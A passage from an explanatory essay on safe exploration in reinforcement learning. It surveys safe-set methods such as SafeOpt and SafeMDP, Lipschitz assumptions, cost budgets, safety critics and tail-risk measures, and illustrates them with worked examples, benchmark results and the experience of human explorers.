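where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two options and L is the most that safety can change per unit of distance. In words, the agent takes the worst value that a safe option might have, subtracts the largest fall that could occur on the way to x′, and accepts x′ if the result is still within the limit.

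The agent then has to decide which safe option to measure. Some options lie near the edge of the safe set, where a high reading would add new options to it, and others may turn out to be the best available. SafeOpt measures whichever option in these two groups has the widest interval. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that always picks the safe option with the highest upper bound. That rule did worse on average because it skipped mediocre options near the edge, even when much better ones lay just beyond them.

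They also tested the algorithm on recorded data. One dataset held the muscle responses of rats with spinal cord injuries to 126 configurations of electrical stimulation, where a bad configuration can be painful and set back recovery. Another held film ratings. Starting from one user's top rating for *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the limit. By its fourth recommendation, a standard algorithm with no safety rule had suggested *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the limit. SafeOpt also made unsafe recommendations in the film tests, but very rarely.

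### A worked example

Suppose a robot moves along a line and its safety value must not fall below 0. The designers have set L = 0.5, meaning that the value can change by at most 0.5 per metre. At position 0, the robot's safety readings average 1.2 with a possible error of 0.2, so the lower bound there is 1.0. The value can't drop below 0 within 1.0 / 0.5 = 2 metres, so the robot may go out to position 2.

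Safety at position 2 could still be anything from 0 to 2.4 (the upper bound of 1.4 plus the largest possible rise), so the robot takes readings there and finds a lower bound of 0.6. This extends the safe set by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 metres, to 3.2.

If the lower bound continues to fall by 0.2 per metre, the next edges are at about 3.9, 4.4 and 4.6 metres. The robot takes shorter and shorter steps and never passes 5 metres, where the lower bound would reach the limit, so it can approach a danger without touching it.

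Now suppose that safety can actually change by 2 per metre. The first certificate was then wrong beyond 0.5 metres, because safety might have reached the limit there. If the robot was lucky and reached position 2 unharmed, its reading of 0.6 would not reveal the mistake, since a fall of 0.4 over two metres is consistent with either value of L. To find out that L was too low, the robot would have to measure a place where safety changes steeply, and it might not survive that.

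Setting L very high can slow exploration or prevent it. If the designers set L to 2, the robot is at first allowed to go only half a metre. On a continuous line, this mostly slows the robot down. With exact readings and a steady fall of 0.2 per metre, it needs 16 measurements to get within a metre of the danger, compared with 4 when L is 0.5. But if the robot can move only in whole metres, it never moves, because a lower bound of 1.0 isn't enough to certify the next position. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) reports that the worst-case L is typically so large that it prevents expansion.

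Some designers therefore do without L. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that some popular variants of SafeOpt calculate the safe set without it, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) relies on the Gaussian process alone. An option then counts as safe if the model's lower bound for it is above the limit. These methods still assume regularity, but through the kernel, the part of the model that sets how closely the values of similar options resemble each other. Designers have to choose the kernel too.

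### When the agent has to travel

A robot moving through a landscape needs a safe way to reach and leave each place it visits, even if the place itself is safe. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adds these requirements to SafeOpt. It kept the simulated rover out of the crater.

SafeMDP admits a new state to its safe set only if the state passes three tests. The lower bound of some state already in the set must certify it, as in SafeOpt. The agent must be able to reach it in one step from the set. The agent must also be able to return to the set, by a route of any length, through certified states only. The agent then picks the most uncertain state from which the set might grow and takes the shortest safe path there. It can plan such paths because it knows exactly where each action leads and is uncertain only about how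 safe each state is.

The proof covers the whole of learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, has explored everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. For this the confidence intervals must be extremely wide. Their half-width is b standard deviations, where

b² = 2B + 300γ·ln³(t/δ).

B limits how complicated the safety function can be, and γ is the most information that t measurements could provide about it. With t = 100, δ = 0.05 and γ as low as 1, b is more than 360.

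In the Mars test, b was about 1.4. At that setting, the true value falls below the lower bound about 8% of the time if the statistical model is right. The designers said that they chose a less cautious setting than the theorem requires, to guarantee safety for each measurement separately, and that they used L only to choose where to measure. They did keep a margin in the slope limit, which they set at 25° although the rover could climb 30°. The rover's success is therefore evidence that the method can work with much narrower intervals than the theorem requires, but it did not test the theorem.

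*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) extends this approach to non-linear systems. Its agent also keeps to places it can reach and return from, and concentrates its measurements near the boundary of the safe set. If L is known, the agent is guaranteed to explore all of that region in finite time, to within a chosen accuracy.

### Why the risk does not grow with every step

The delivery robot's chance of survival fell with every trip. The guarantee for safe sets does not weaken in this way, and the proof in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) shows why.

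Their agent moves on a finite grid, has a safe seed, and knows L and where each action leads. It estimates the safety of a state s by a weighted average of all measurements taken within a distance λ of s. This estimate can be wrong because the measurements are noisy and because they may come from neighbouring states, whose safety can differ from that of s by up to Lλ. Taking more measurements reduces only the error from noise. The agent adds bounds on the two errors to get the half-width of its confidence interval.

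In the first part of the proof, Murali and colleagues make the intervals wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they all contain the true values for every state at all times. One of their tests used a grid of 400 states, each with two unknown quantities, safety and reward, and set δ = 0.05. That gave 800 sequences of intervals. Each was allowed a probability of 0.05/800, or about 0.006%, of ever being wrong, so the probability that any of them is ever wrong is at most 5%.

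The rest of the proof is an induction and involves no further chance. Assume that all the intervals are right. The safe set contains only safe states at the start, because it is the safe seed. Now suppose that it contains only safe states at some later time, and that the agent wants to add a new state s. It may do so only if some state s′ already in the set satisfies l(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ ξ, where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between them. It follows that

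g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ l(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ ξ.

The first inequality holds because safety can't fall faster than L, the second because the interval for s′ is right, and the third because of the rule for adding states. So s is safe as well, and the set still contains only safe states. Since the agent never leaves the set, it never violates the limit.

The agent's safety therefore depends entirely on whether its intervals are right. If they are, taking more steps adds no risk. In the proof, a wrong seed invalidates the start of the induction, an L that is too low breaks the first inequality, and noise of an unexpected kind can break the second. In any of these cases, δ is no longer the probability of a violation, and the agent may be unable to tell.

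Murali and colleagues designed their method mainly to save computing time. The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, while updating their average takes the same small amount however many there are. On simulated Martian terrain, their agent finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The saving matters for a rover with a small computer, but their agent needs more steps to expand its safe set, and on a real rover each step also takes time and energy.

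### What the agent never finds

In the worked example, the robot never got past 5 metres. Suppose the ground is unsafe from 5 to 7 metres and the best position is at 8 metres, so the robot will never find it. Even an agent that could jump to 8 metres would not be allowed to, because any measurement from the near side that certified that position as safe would also certify the unsafe ground in between.

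Sui and colleagues regard this as a limit on every safe algorithm with the same information. They define the safely reachable set as the seed plus all the options that can be certified safe, step by step, from measurements accurate to within ε. No algorithm that learns values only to within ε can establish that anything outside this set is safe. They therefore compare SafeOpt with the best option in the set, not the best overall. With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt finds an option whose value is within ε of that best one and never makes an unsafe choice.

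Because the robot can measure safety only to within ε, it can't certify some ground that is safe. If true safety falls from 1.0 at position 0 by 0.2 per metre, and ε is 0.1, the robot can't certify anything beyond 4.5 metres, although the ground is safe up to 5.

How much reward the agent gives up depends on the shape of the reward function, and the agent cannot measure the loss from inside the set of options it can safely reach. In one test, Sui and colleagues generated 100 random functions and started SafeOpt from 100 different seeds on each. An algorithm with no safety rule had negative regret, meaning that it did better than the best safely reachable option, because it found better options outside the reachable set. It also made a number of unsafe choices along the way.

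An agent that stays within this limit gives up asymptotic optimality, so the theorem about destruction doesn't apply to it. If its designers know of a second seed on the far side of the gap, they can supply it.

*Transductive Active Learning* points out that SafeOpt also wastes measurements by expanding the safe set in all directions, including into regions it already knows are worse than the best option found so far. The paper proposes expanding the set only where the optimum might still lie. This takes fewer measurements, but the agent still can't cross a gap between safe regions.

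### How the safe region and the model limit each other

SafeMDP requires the agent to know where each action leads. A real robot often doesn't, so it needs a good model of its own movements to know where it can safely go. But it can collect data for that model only where it can safely go. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) examines where this cycle of exploring and improving the model ends.

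Their agent's model gives, for each state and action, the next states that the agent can't yet rule out. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which the agent can continue forever without violating the safety limit. Every next state that the model allows from these pairs must be within the limit and have at least one action in the zone. The agent finds the largest such zone, collects data throughout it, uses the data to rule out some possible next states, and then looks for a larger zone.

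Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less precise. They call it an equilibrium when both stop improving. The model may still be uncertain about what lies outside the zone, but the agent cannot safely reduce that uncertainty any further. If the largest zone consists of separate regions, the agent will probably explore only the one it started in.

They also prove that some regularity assumption is necessary. To enlarge the zone, the agent has to rule out bad results for actions outside it using only data from inside, which is possible only if those data are related to what happens outside. Yang and colleagues connect the two with a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics, which limits how much the next state can change when the state or action changes a little.

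In their simplest test, the agent controls an object on a line by changing its speed, and must keep both position and speed within fixed ranges. With L set to its true value of 1.73, the agent explored all of the largest feasible zone in eight rounds. With L set to 1.90, it still explored the whole zone but took ten rounds. With L set to 2.00, only about 16% too high, it stopped after exploring about 1% of the zone.

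The size of the starting region mattered just as much. At first the agent knew the exact dynamics only near the centre, when the object was almost at rest. When Yang and colleagues halved the radius of this region from 2 to 1, the explored share fell from 100% to 0.44%. If the first data rule out too few possible results, the zone doesn't grow and the agent gets no new data, so exploration stalls.

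In a second test, with a pendulum, the agent explored only about half of the largest feasible zone, even with the default settings. It may have fallen short partly because the method uses a computational shortcut to avoid another NP-hard problem, ruling out every impossible result. In a third test, a unicycle had to avoid an obstacle, and the agent explored about 96% of the largest feasible zone. The agent committed no violations in any of the three tasks.

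Yang and colleagues advise designers who don't know the true L to start with a high value and lower it gradually until the agent explores a reasonable area, but never to go below the true value. That last condition is hard to follow, because these designers can't tell when they have reached the true value. The paper suggests estimating L from how steeply the measured results change between pairs of points in data collected earlier. This helps if the data include the steepest places, but a safely collected dataset may well leave them out.

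### Starting from a policy that already works

Many machines already have a controller that runs them safely but not very well. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) starts from such a controller, and gives driving rules for autonomous cars and expert settings for mobile phone networks as examples. The agent explores in episodes without any reward, and must learn enough to find a near-optimal policy for any reward and cost limit specified afterwards.

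They prove that, up to a constant factor, their two algorithms need no more episodes than the best comparable algorithms without a safety rule. This seems to conflict with what SafeOpt gives up for safety, but "safe" means something different in the two results.

Here the requirement is a cap τ on the expected cost of each episode. The safe baseline policy must stay below the cap by some margin κ, called the slack. Costs are scaled so that no episode's cost can exceed 1. Suppose τ = 0.10 and the baseline has an expected cost of 0.06, so the slack is 0.04. The agent begins by following the baseline, except that at one step in the episode it acts at random with probability 0.02. This can raise the expected cost by at most 0.02, to 0.08, which is still under the cap.

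The agent follows the baseline until it has enough data to estimate the baseline's cost reliably. After that it may use any policy whose estimated cost, plus an allowance for error, is at most 0.08, and it still reserves the remaining 0.02 for random actions. Among these policies it chooses the one whose results it is least sure about. Exploration ends when the agent has little uncertainty left about even that policy.

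The method needs slack to start. If the baseline's expected cost were already 0.10, any random action might push it over the cap, and the agent would have to repeat the baseline forever. The smaller the slack, the fewer random actions the agent can take at first.

Slack also explains why no gap stops this agent. Because the cap applies to expected cost, the agent can mix policies. With the numbers above, it could follow the worst possible policy, with a cost of 1, in 4% of episodes and the baseline in the rest. The expected cost would be 0.96 × 0.06 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.0976, which is within the cap. So the agent can visit any part of the environment, however dangerous, if it does so rarely enough.

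Huang and colleagues describe their result as zero constraint violation with high probability. This is true by their definition, because with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays under the cap τ in every episode of exploration. But if a crash costs 1 and τ is 0.10, a robot could crash in a tenth of its episodes without violating the constraint. This kind of guarantee makes sense for power consumption in a phone network, one of their examples, but unless τ is tiny, it offers little protection for a single robot that nobody will replace.

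### What happens without a seed

Requiring a seed is a strong assumption, and Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) work out what an agent can achieve without one. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, they assume that a safe policy exists but that the agent doesn't know it. They agree that such an agent can't avoid every violation. They measure violations by adding up the amount by which the agent exceeds the limit at each step, so a very safe step can't compensate for a dangerous one.

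Their agent at first treats every state as safe. As it encounters unsafe states, it works backwards to find the states from which it might be unable to avoid them, and stays away from those too. Apart from smaller terms and logarithmic factors, total violation grows in proportion to √(ST), where S is the number of states and T the number of steps. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on S and T in general. Running the agent four times as long roughly doubles the total, so violations become rarer but may never stop. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear margin, the agent recognises such states sooner and the total hardly grows with time.

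Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, reach a similar result for environments with very many states. They contrast their method with earlier ones, which avoided violations by assuming a known safe action in every state or a known map of safe moves. They argue that an agent without this knowledge should explore aggressively and try apparently risky actions early, so that it knows how to behave safely for most of its life. This is sensible if the agent can survive its early mistakes, but where one mistake is fatal, the advice has the same weakness as the classical theorems about regret.

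The table lists what designers must supply for each method and the guarantee they get. Each guarantee holds only if the information in the middle column is correct.

| Method | What it needs beforehand | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Return-based exploration (Moldovan and Abbeel) | Correct probabilities for the possible environments | For each plan, a chosen minimum probability of getting home |
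| SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues) | Safe seed, L, limits on noise and on the complexity of the safety function | With probability at least 1 − δ, no violation during learning and a nearly best safely reachable option |
| SafeMDP (*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*) | The same, and where each action leads | The same protection from violations, always with a safe way back, and full exploration of the safely reachable states |
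| Local averages (Murali and colleagues) | Safe seed, L, noise level, and where each action leads | With probability at least 1 − δ, no violation during learning and a nearly best policy within the safe set |
| Equilibrium of zone and model (Yang and colleagues) | A starting zone, L for the dynamics, and a model that never rules out the truth | No violation, and a zone that never shrinks |
| Safe baseline policy (Huang and colleagues) | A policy with slack κ below the cost cap | With probability at least 1 − δ, expected cost under the cap in every episode, for almost no extra data |
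| No seed (Xiong and colleagues) | Only that a safe policy exists | Total violation that grows roughly as √(ST) |

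## The view that the risk of exploring can be reduced but not removed

Designers can rarely be sure that this information is correct, so many researchers conclude that the realistic aim is to make disasters rare. On this view, an exploring agent always runs some risk, and the important questions are how large the risk is, how quickly it falls and whether the people affected accept it.

### How human explorers limit their risk

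In September 2004, the year after the space shuttle Columbia was lost, NASA invited astronauts, mountaineers, divers and cave explorers to a symposium on risk. *Risk and Exploration* (Dick and Cowing, 2005) collects the talks. In *The Lessons of Titanic and other Reflections*, the film director James Cameron called it "absurd" to assume that people can do unprecedented things in complete safety. Cameron, who had led dives to the wreck of the Titanic, argued that if safety mattered most, nobody would go to Mars for 10,000 years. He still left as little as possible to chance. His teams tested everything beforehand and prepared three plans, expecting to be down to the third by the first morning at sea.

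The mountaineer Ed Viesturs first tried to climb Everest in 1987. Such a climb takes about two months. He and his partner turned back within 300 feet of the summit because it was late, the weather was changing, and they thought they could probably get up but not down again. Climbing, Viesturs said, "has to be a round trip". Moldovan and Abbeel gave their simulated rover the same rule. Viesturs reached the summit three years later. In 1996 his team turned back again because the weather looked wrong. Two of his friends led their groups on towards the summit the next day, and eight people died in a storm.

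William Stone, who explores flooded caves, described a project in Florida on which divers swam up to 10 kilometres with enough reserves to get back four times over. They carried two complete life-support systems and had a way to abandon the dive from any point. Before each dive they rehearsed for 12 hours or more, while colleagues simulated emergencies such as vehicle breakdowns or the loss of half their life support. Stone's main rule was that a diver who felt uneasy 50 feet into a tunnel should turn back.

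Michael Gernhardt, an astronaut and former commercial diver, put the trade-off into an equation:

utility = P(success) × reward − P(failure) × cost.

He said that professionals who don't usually get a large positive number either die or go out of business. The equation treats death as a finite loss, so a big enough reward can justify almost any risk of it. Gernhardt's team instead used a fixed limit for the risk of decompression sickness on spacewalks. Astronauts can get it, as divers do, because their suits are at low pressure. In ground trials of the shuttle procedure the rate was 25%, and a committee had to decide afterward whether that was safe. Gernhardt remarked that one can always find somebody to say yes and somebody to say no. For the space station, his team spent a year agreeing on a limit in advance. They chose a risk of at most 15%, with 95% confidence, because their data showed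 serious symptoms only at higher levels. He expected to control such risks but "never totally eliminate them".

These speakers are the explorers who survived. Stone had lost 16 well-qualified friends in 18 years, and said they had gone a little too far when they should have turned back. Nobody at the symposium could say how many equally careful explorers had died, so the talks show what experienced people do about risk but not how much it helps.

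*Better safe than sorry* (2016) reports two experiments in which people looked for the highest point of an unknown function while trying to avoid any value below a danger line. In related experiments, a Gaussian process model that picks points by a safe-optimisation rule fitted people's choices well, and people changed where they sampled depending on how risky the task was. People therefore seem to explore somewhat like SafeOpt, although this finding doesn't show how often they crossed the line.

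### What a clean record can prove

Explorers and engineers often point to a long run without accidents. How much this proves is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean record a 5% chance is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

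After n clean trials, one can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no more than about 3/n.

Gernhardt mentioned an underwater habitat off Florida from which divers had made over 27,000 excursions with a perfect safety record. By the rule of three, the true accident rate could still be as high as 3/27,000, or one in 9,000. At that rate, the next 27,000 dives would include three accidents on average. A team needs about 20 trials without a case to show that decompression sickness occurs no more than 15% of the time, and about three million clean runs to show that a robot fails less than once in a million runs.

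The rule also assumes that future trials will be like past ones, but an explorer's often aren't. Cameron made this point about the Titanic. Its captain was about to retire after an unblemished career, during which he had learned that full speed was safe on a clear, calm night. But the new ships took longer to stop and turn than the ones he had learned on. Before the loss of Columbia, NASA knew from many earlier missions that foam could break off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle. Engineers had analysed the problem twenty years earlier and concluded that it was not a serious threat.

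The guarantees for safe sets come from proofs rather than from a clean record, but they also allow some risk. Suppose a company gives each of 1,000 independent robots a guarantee with δ = 0.05. The guarantee permits up to 50 of them, on average, to violate the safety limit while learning. If each robot actually has a 5% risk, at least one will almost certainly violate the limit. The true risk may be much lower, since δ is only an upper limit. To be 95% sure that no robot in the fleet violates the limit, the company can give each robot a δ of 0.05/1,000, or 0.005%. In the formula for SafeMDP's confidence intervals, with the other numbers as before, this raises the half-width from about 360 standard deviations to about 960. With such wide intervals, an agent needs far more data before it can certify anything new.

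A proof can also be wrong, or can start from a false assumption. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) deals with this problem for particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A),

so the risk is at least P(X | not A)·P(not A), however small a risk the argument itself gives. Suppose a proof limits a robot's risk to 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the designers set L too low, and a 20% chance of a violation if they did. The total risk is then at least 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%, or ten times the stated limit. The paper admits that both of these numbers are very hard to estimate. It also reports that the safety argument for an earlier collider had a significant flaw, which the experts missed at the time.

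The best argument that the risk can't be removed is that even a flawless calculation depends on assumptions that may be false. Designers can test these assumptions to reduce P(not A), the probability that they are false, but can't justify setting it to zero.

### How risk adds up over a lifetime

If the risk halves with every action, the total risk stays small, as in the earlier example, but it can also stay small when the risk falls more slowly. The table compares three agents. The first has a risk of 0.001 at every step. The other two start with ten times that risk, but their risk falls as the number of steps, t, grows.

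| Risk at step t | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps | Chance of surviving 1,000,000 steps | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/t | 93% | 87% | 0 |
| 0.01/t² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

For the third agent, the risks add up to 0.01 × π²/6, or about 1.6%, over infinitely many steps. For the second, they add up to infinity, so disaster is eventually certain, but the sum grows so slowly that the agent has a 50% chance of lasting about 10³⁰ steps. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues about agents that must try everything does not distinguish between the first agent and the second, though the difference would certainly matter to an owner.

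A designer can make the third agent's lifetime risk as low as they like by choosing a smaller starting risk. A high-probability guarantee provides no more than that, so people who think risk can only be reduced concede a good deal to those who think safe exploration is possible. Part of their remaining disagreement is about what counts as "safe". A lifetime risk of 1.6% might be fine for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for an agent that runs a power grid.

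The rest of the disagreement is about how anyone could know the risk is falling. After n steps without a failure, the record supports an upper limit on the risk of 3/n. That limit falls only as fast as 1/n, so a clean record can't show that the risk falls as fast as 1/t². Someone who starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely should give a robot that has survived n steps only about an even chance of surviving another n. To do better, the agent needs other information about its situation, such as a regularity assumption or a good model, and that information may be wrong.

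### Training to a cost budget

Much practical work on safe reinforcement learning does without such assumptions. The agent is a neural network that learns about danger as it learns about reward, by experience, and its designers set a cost budget, d, for the average run. The usual training technique is the Lagrangian method, which looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of { R(π) − λ·(C(π) − d) }.

R(π) and C(π) are the policy's expected reward and expected cost, and λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. The program first changes the policy to increase expected reward minus the total penalty. It then raises λ if the average cost in recent runs was above the limit and lowers it if the average was below.

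Suppose the budget is 25, λ starts at 0, and the program raises λ by 0.01 for each unit over budget and lowers it by 0.01 for each unit under. The first runs average 60, so λ rises to 0.35. The next runs average 45, and λ rises to 0.55. The policy becomes more careful, the runs now average 20, and λ falls to 0.50. Nobody has to choose a penalty in advance, since training finds one that fits the budget. But the penalty rises only after the agent has gone over budget, and at the start, when the agent knows least, there is no penalty for danger.

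In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. The three robots are a wheeled car, a four-legged walker and a simpler robot that can only turn and move on a flat surface. The space contains dangerous patches of ground, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects, which the program rearranges at the start of every episode. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit was 25 steps with an unsafe contact per episode. They trained the simple robot and the car for 10 million steps each and the walker for 100 million.

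The table gives averages over 18 environments, scaled so that PPO, an ordinary algorithm that ignores cost, is 1. TRPO is another ordinary algorithm, and CPO is meant to keep the agent within its budget at every update.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess over budget | Cost during all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
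| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian agents ended up close to the budget and had about a quarter of the accidents during training, but they earned only a quarter to a third of the reward. With the walker they learned almost nothing useful, and PPO with the Lagrangian method earned zero reward to two decimal places. CPO had the strongest theoretical guarantee but exceeded the budget in nearly every environment, which Ray and colleagues attributed to approximation errors.

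Under a budget of this kind, a car that stayed exactly on budget for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes, would still make 250,000 unsafe contacts while learning. Agents that learn only from their latest runs have to keep having accidents to keep learning about them. Ray and colleagues saw this as a limit of such algorithms, and thought that agents with a memory of past events or a model of the world might do better.

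### Critics that block risky actions

A safety critic is a second neural network that estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure, so the agent can check the action before taking it. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate this probability. An ordinary critic may be badly wrong about actions the agent has seldom tried, and if the agent trusts an estimate that is too low, it will take the action. Their training rule raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers those for actions in the record of past experience, so the critic rates unfamiliar actions as more dangerous than it would from the data alone.

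The agent's policy proposes an action, and the agent takes it only if the critic's estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise the policy proposes another, up to 100 times. If none passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate, even though it is over the threshold. The threshold is

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V),

where χ is the highest failure rate the designers will accept, V is the failure rate in the last round of training and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.10 and V = 0.04, the threshold is 0.0006. If V rises above χ, the threshold drops below zero, no estimated probability can pass, and the agent always takes the action that looks least dangerous.

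In five simulated tasks with robot arms, walking and navigation, the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration. They did not aim for zero failures, because their agent starts with no model of the world and learns about safety only by finding out whether it has just failed. They write that such an agent must fail a few times during training and "hence 0 failures is impossible". This is correct for an agent that learns about danger only from its own failures, but the rovers in the last section also had a safe seed and a regularity assumption.

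They also prove a limit on the failure rate of each new policy. With high probability, it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2D)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the error from having only a limited number of runs, Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates danger, D limits how much the policy may change in one update, and ε_C measures how much the new policy's actions can raise or lower the expected failures from any one state. The last term can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01 it is about 1,400 × ε_C, which is 1.4 even when ε_C is only 0.001. A probability can't exceed 1, so a limit above 1 is uninformative. The theorem is therefore informative only if policies change very little or the critic is pessimistic enough for the third term to cancel the fourth. It does show that the limit falls as the critic overestimates danger more, but a very pessimistic critic also blocks many harmless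 actions.

### Violations during training since 2025

In recent benchmarks, agents still go over budget while they learn. *CRAX* (2026) measures the average overshoot across training as a fraction of the budget, so a score of 0 means an agent never went over. The P3O algorithm learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but had the highest overshoot on every task except one. On a task with a humanoid robot, its average overshoot was larger than the budget.

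*MC-CPO* (2026) applies a Lagrangian penalty to a simulated tutoring system that can raise student engagement by taking an action that breaks its teaching constraints. Without the penalty, the system learned to take that action almost always. It earned a reward of 0.999, nearly the maximum, and broke a constraint in nearly every episode. With the penalty, it earned 0.600, about as much as a safe policy can earn there, and its violation rate stayed near zero after an initial period. The paper also tests a filter that blocks bad actions only after training, so during training that system behaved exactly like the one with no protection.

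*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a theoretical result for an agent that starts with an estimation phase, during which its policies may violate the constraint by a limited amount. After that phase, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy violates the constraint. The upper bound on the phase's length grows with the square of the number of states, so the agent may need a long time to reach this level of safety.

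*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) has the agent use a predictive model to estimate where dangerous regions begin and abort an attempt when it gets too close. The agent had no violations in ten separate training runs, while the other methods that lacked an oracle (an outside source that already knows which actions are safe) still had some. However, it aborted many attempts early in training, and a real robot can use this method only if it has a safe way to stop. Ten runs without a violation are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with violations in up to 26% of runs (the 3/n estimate is slightly too high for so few runs). The result suggests that a good predictive model can prevent many accidents, but ten runs are too few to put a useful limit on the risk.

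### The same average, very different runs

The main objection to cost budgets is that they limit only the average cost. A policy can meet a budget of 25 by incurring a cost of 25 in every run, or by incurring none in 99 runs out of 100 and 2,500 in the other. If a cost of 25 means scratched paint and 2,500 means a destroyed robot, no owner would consider the two policies equally safe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and may be unacceptable during training.

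A budget of d limits how often bad runs can happen. Because costs are never negative, the share of runs with a cost of z or more can't exceed d/z. With a budget of 25, at most 2.5% of runs can have a cost of 1,000 or more. That is a weak assurance for a machine that will make thousands of runs, and it applies only while the policy is within its budget, which it often isn't during training.

One reply is to limit the average cost of the worst runs, the tail of the distribution. Over the worst 5% of runs, the steady policy averages 25. One in five of the other policy's worst runs costs 2,500, so its average is 500. A cap of 100 on this average would allow the first policy and forbid the second. But the agent has to estimate the average from few examples, since only five of every 100 runs are in the worst 5%. If a disaster happens once in 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that 100 runs will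 contain none, and the estimate will then not account for it.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, tested WCSAC, a tail-risk method that limits the average cost of the worst half of runs. In most versions of a simple task, where an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle, WCSAC finished within its budget but settled for a cautious policy with a mediocre reward. In one version, where the best possible score was between −11 and −12, WCSAC scored about −18, while a method that limits only the average cost scored about −16 and also finished within the budget. On three harder robot tasks with a budget of 25, WCSAC's final policies exceeded the budget, with average costs of 93, 42 and 75. A tail-risk limit expresses what a designer wants better than a limit on average cost does, but the algorithm may still fail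 to meet it.

Eckel and colleagues propose looking at how long each violation lasts. They argue that a long stay in a dangerous area is usually worse than several brief ones, and teaches the agent less about where the boundary is. For example, they compare two paths with about the same total cost, one with up to eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three.

To calculate their measure, they divide the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. They then take the highest result from each batch of episodes and average the worst tenth of these batch results. They do this separately for each third of training, since agents usually explore most at the start.

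On the hardest version of the circle task, WCSAC and CPO both had an average cost of 0.11 per step over the whole of training. But in the last third of training, WCSAC scored 0.50 on the new measure and CPO scored 0.20. Episodes had 50 steps, so these scores correspond to about 25 unsafe steps in a row for WCSAC and 10 for CPO. A comparison of only the finished policies would have made WCSAC look like the safer learner, because its policy had almost no cost per episode, while CPO's had a cost of 8.3, against a budget of 5.

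Agents that learned only from their latest runs had shorter unsafe stretches as training went on. Agents that stored and reused old experience showed no clear improvement, and some got worse towards the end. Ray and colleagues had hoped that this kind of memory would reduce accidents during training. The results come from three runs of each algorithm and aren't conclusive, but they suggest that memory alone is not enough to do this.

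Total cost can also mislead when an accident ends the episode. In a task with a hopping robot, one method had lower costs than another early in training, mainly because its episodes were much shorter. Dividing cost by episode length corrects for this, and by that measure the first method looked more dangerous.

The measure can give good scores to unsafe agents. TRPO with the Lagrangian method got the best late scores on three versions of the circle task because it had stopped exploring and took the shortest way through the forbidden area every time. Its average cost was about 9, well over the budget of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading the score together with the total cost. The measure also does not suit accidents that take only one step. A robot that walks safely for 49 steps and falls off a cliff on the 50th gets a score of 0.02, which is better than any algorithm got in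 their tests.

A more radical reply is to set the budget to zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that any positive budget contains an arbitrary decision about acceptable risk, often chosen because the agent can't learn with less. Because costs can't be negative, their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero, so the objection about averages no longer applies. A zero budget is a good definition of the finished policy that designers of dangerous machines want, but it doesn't tell the agent how to learn that policy. An agent that learns about danger only from its own costs exceeds the budget the first time it incurs one.

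## The view that a mentor or a simulator should meet the dangers first

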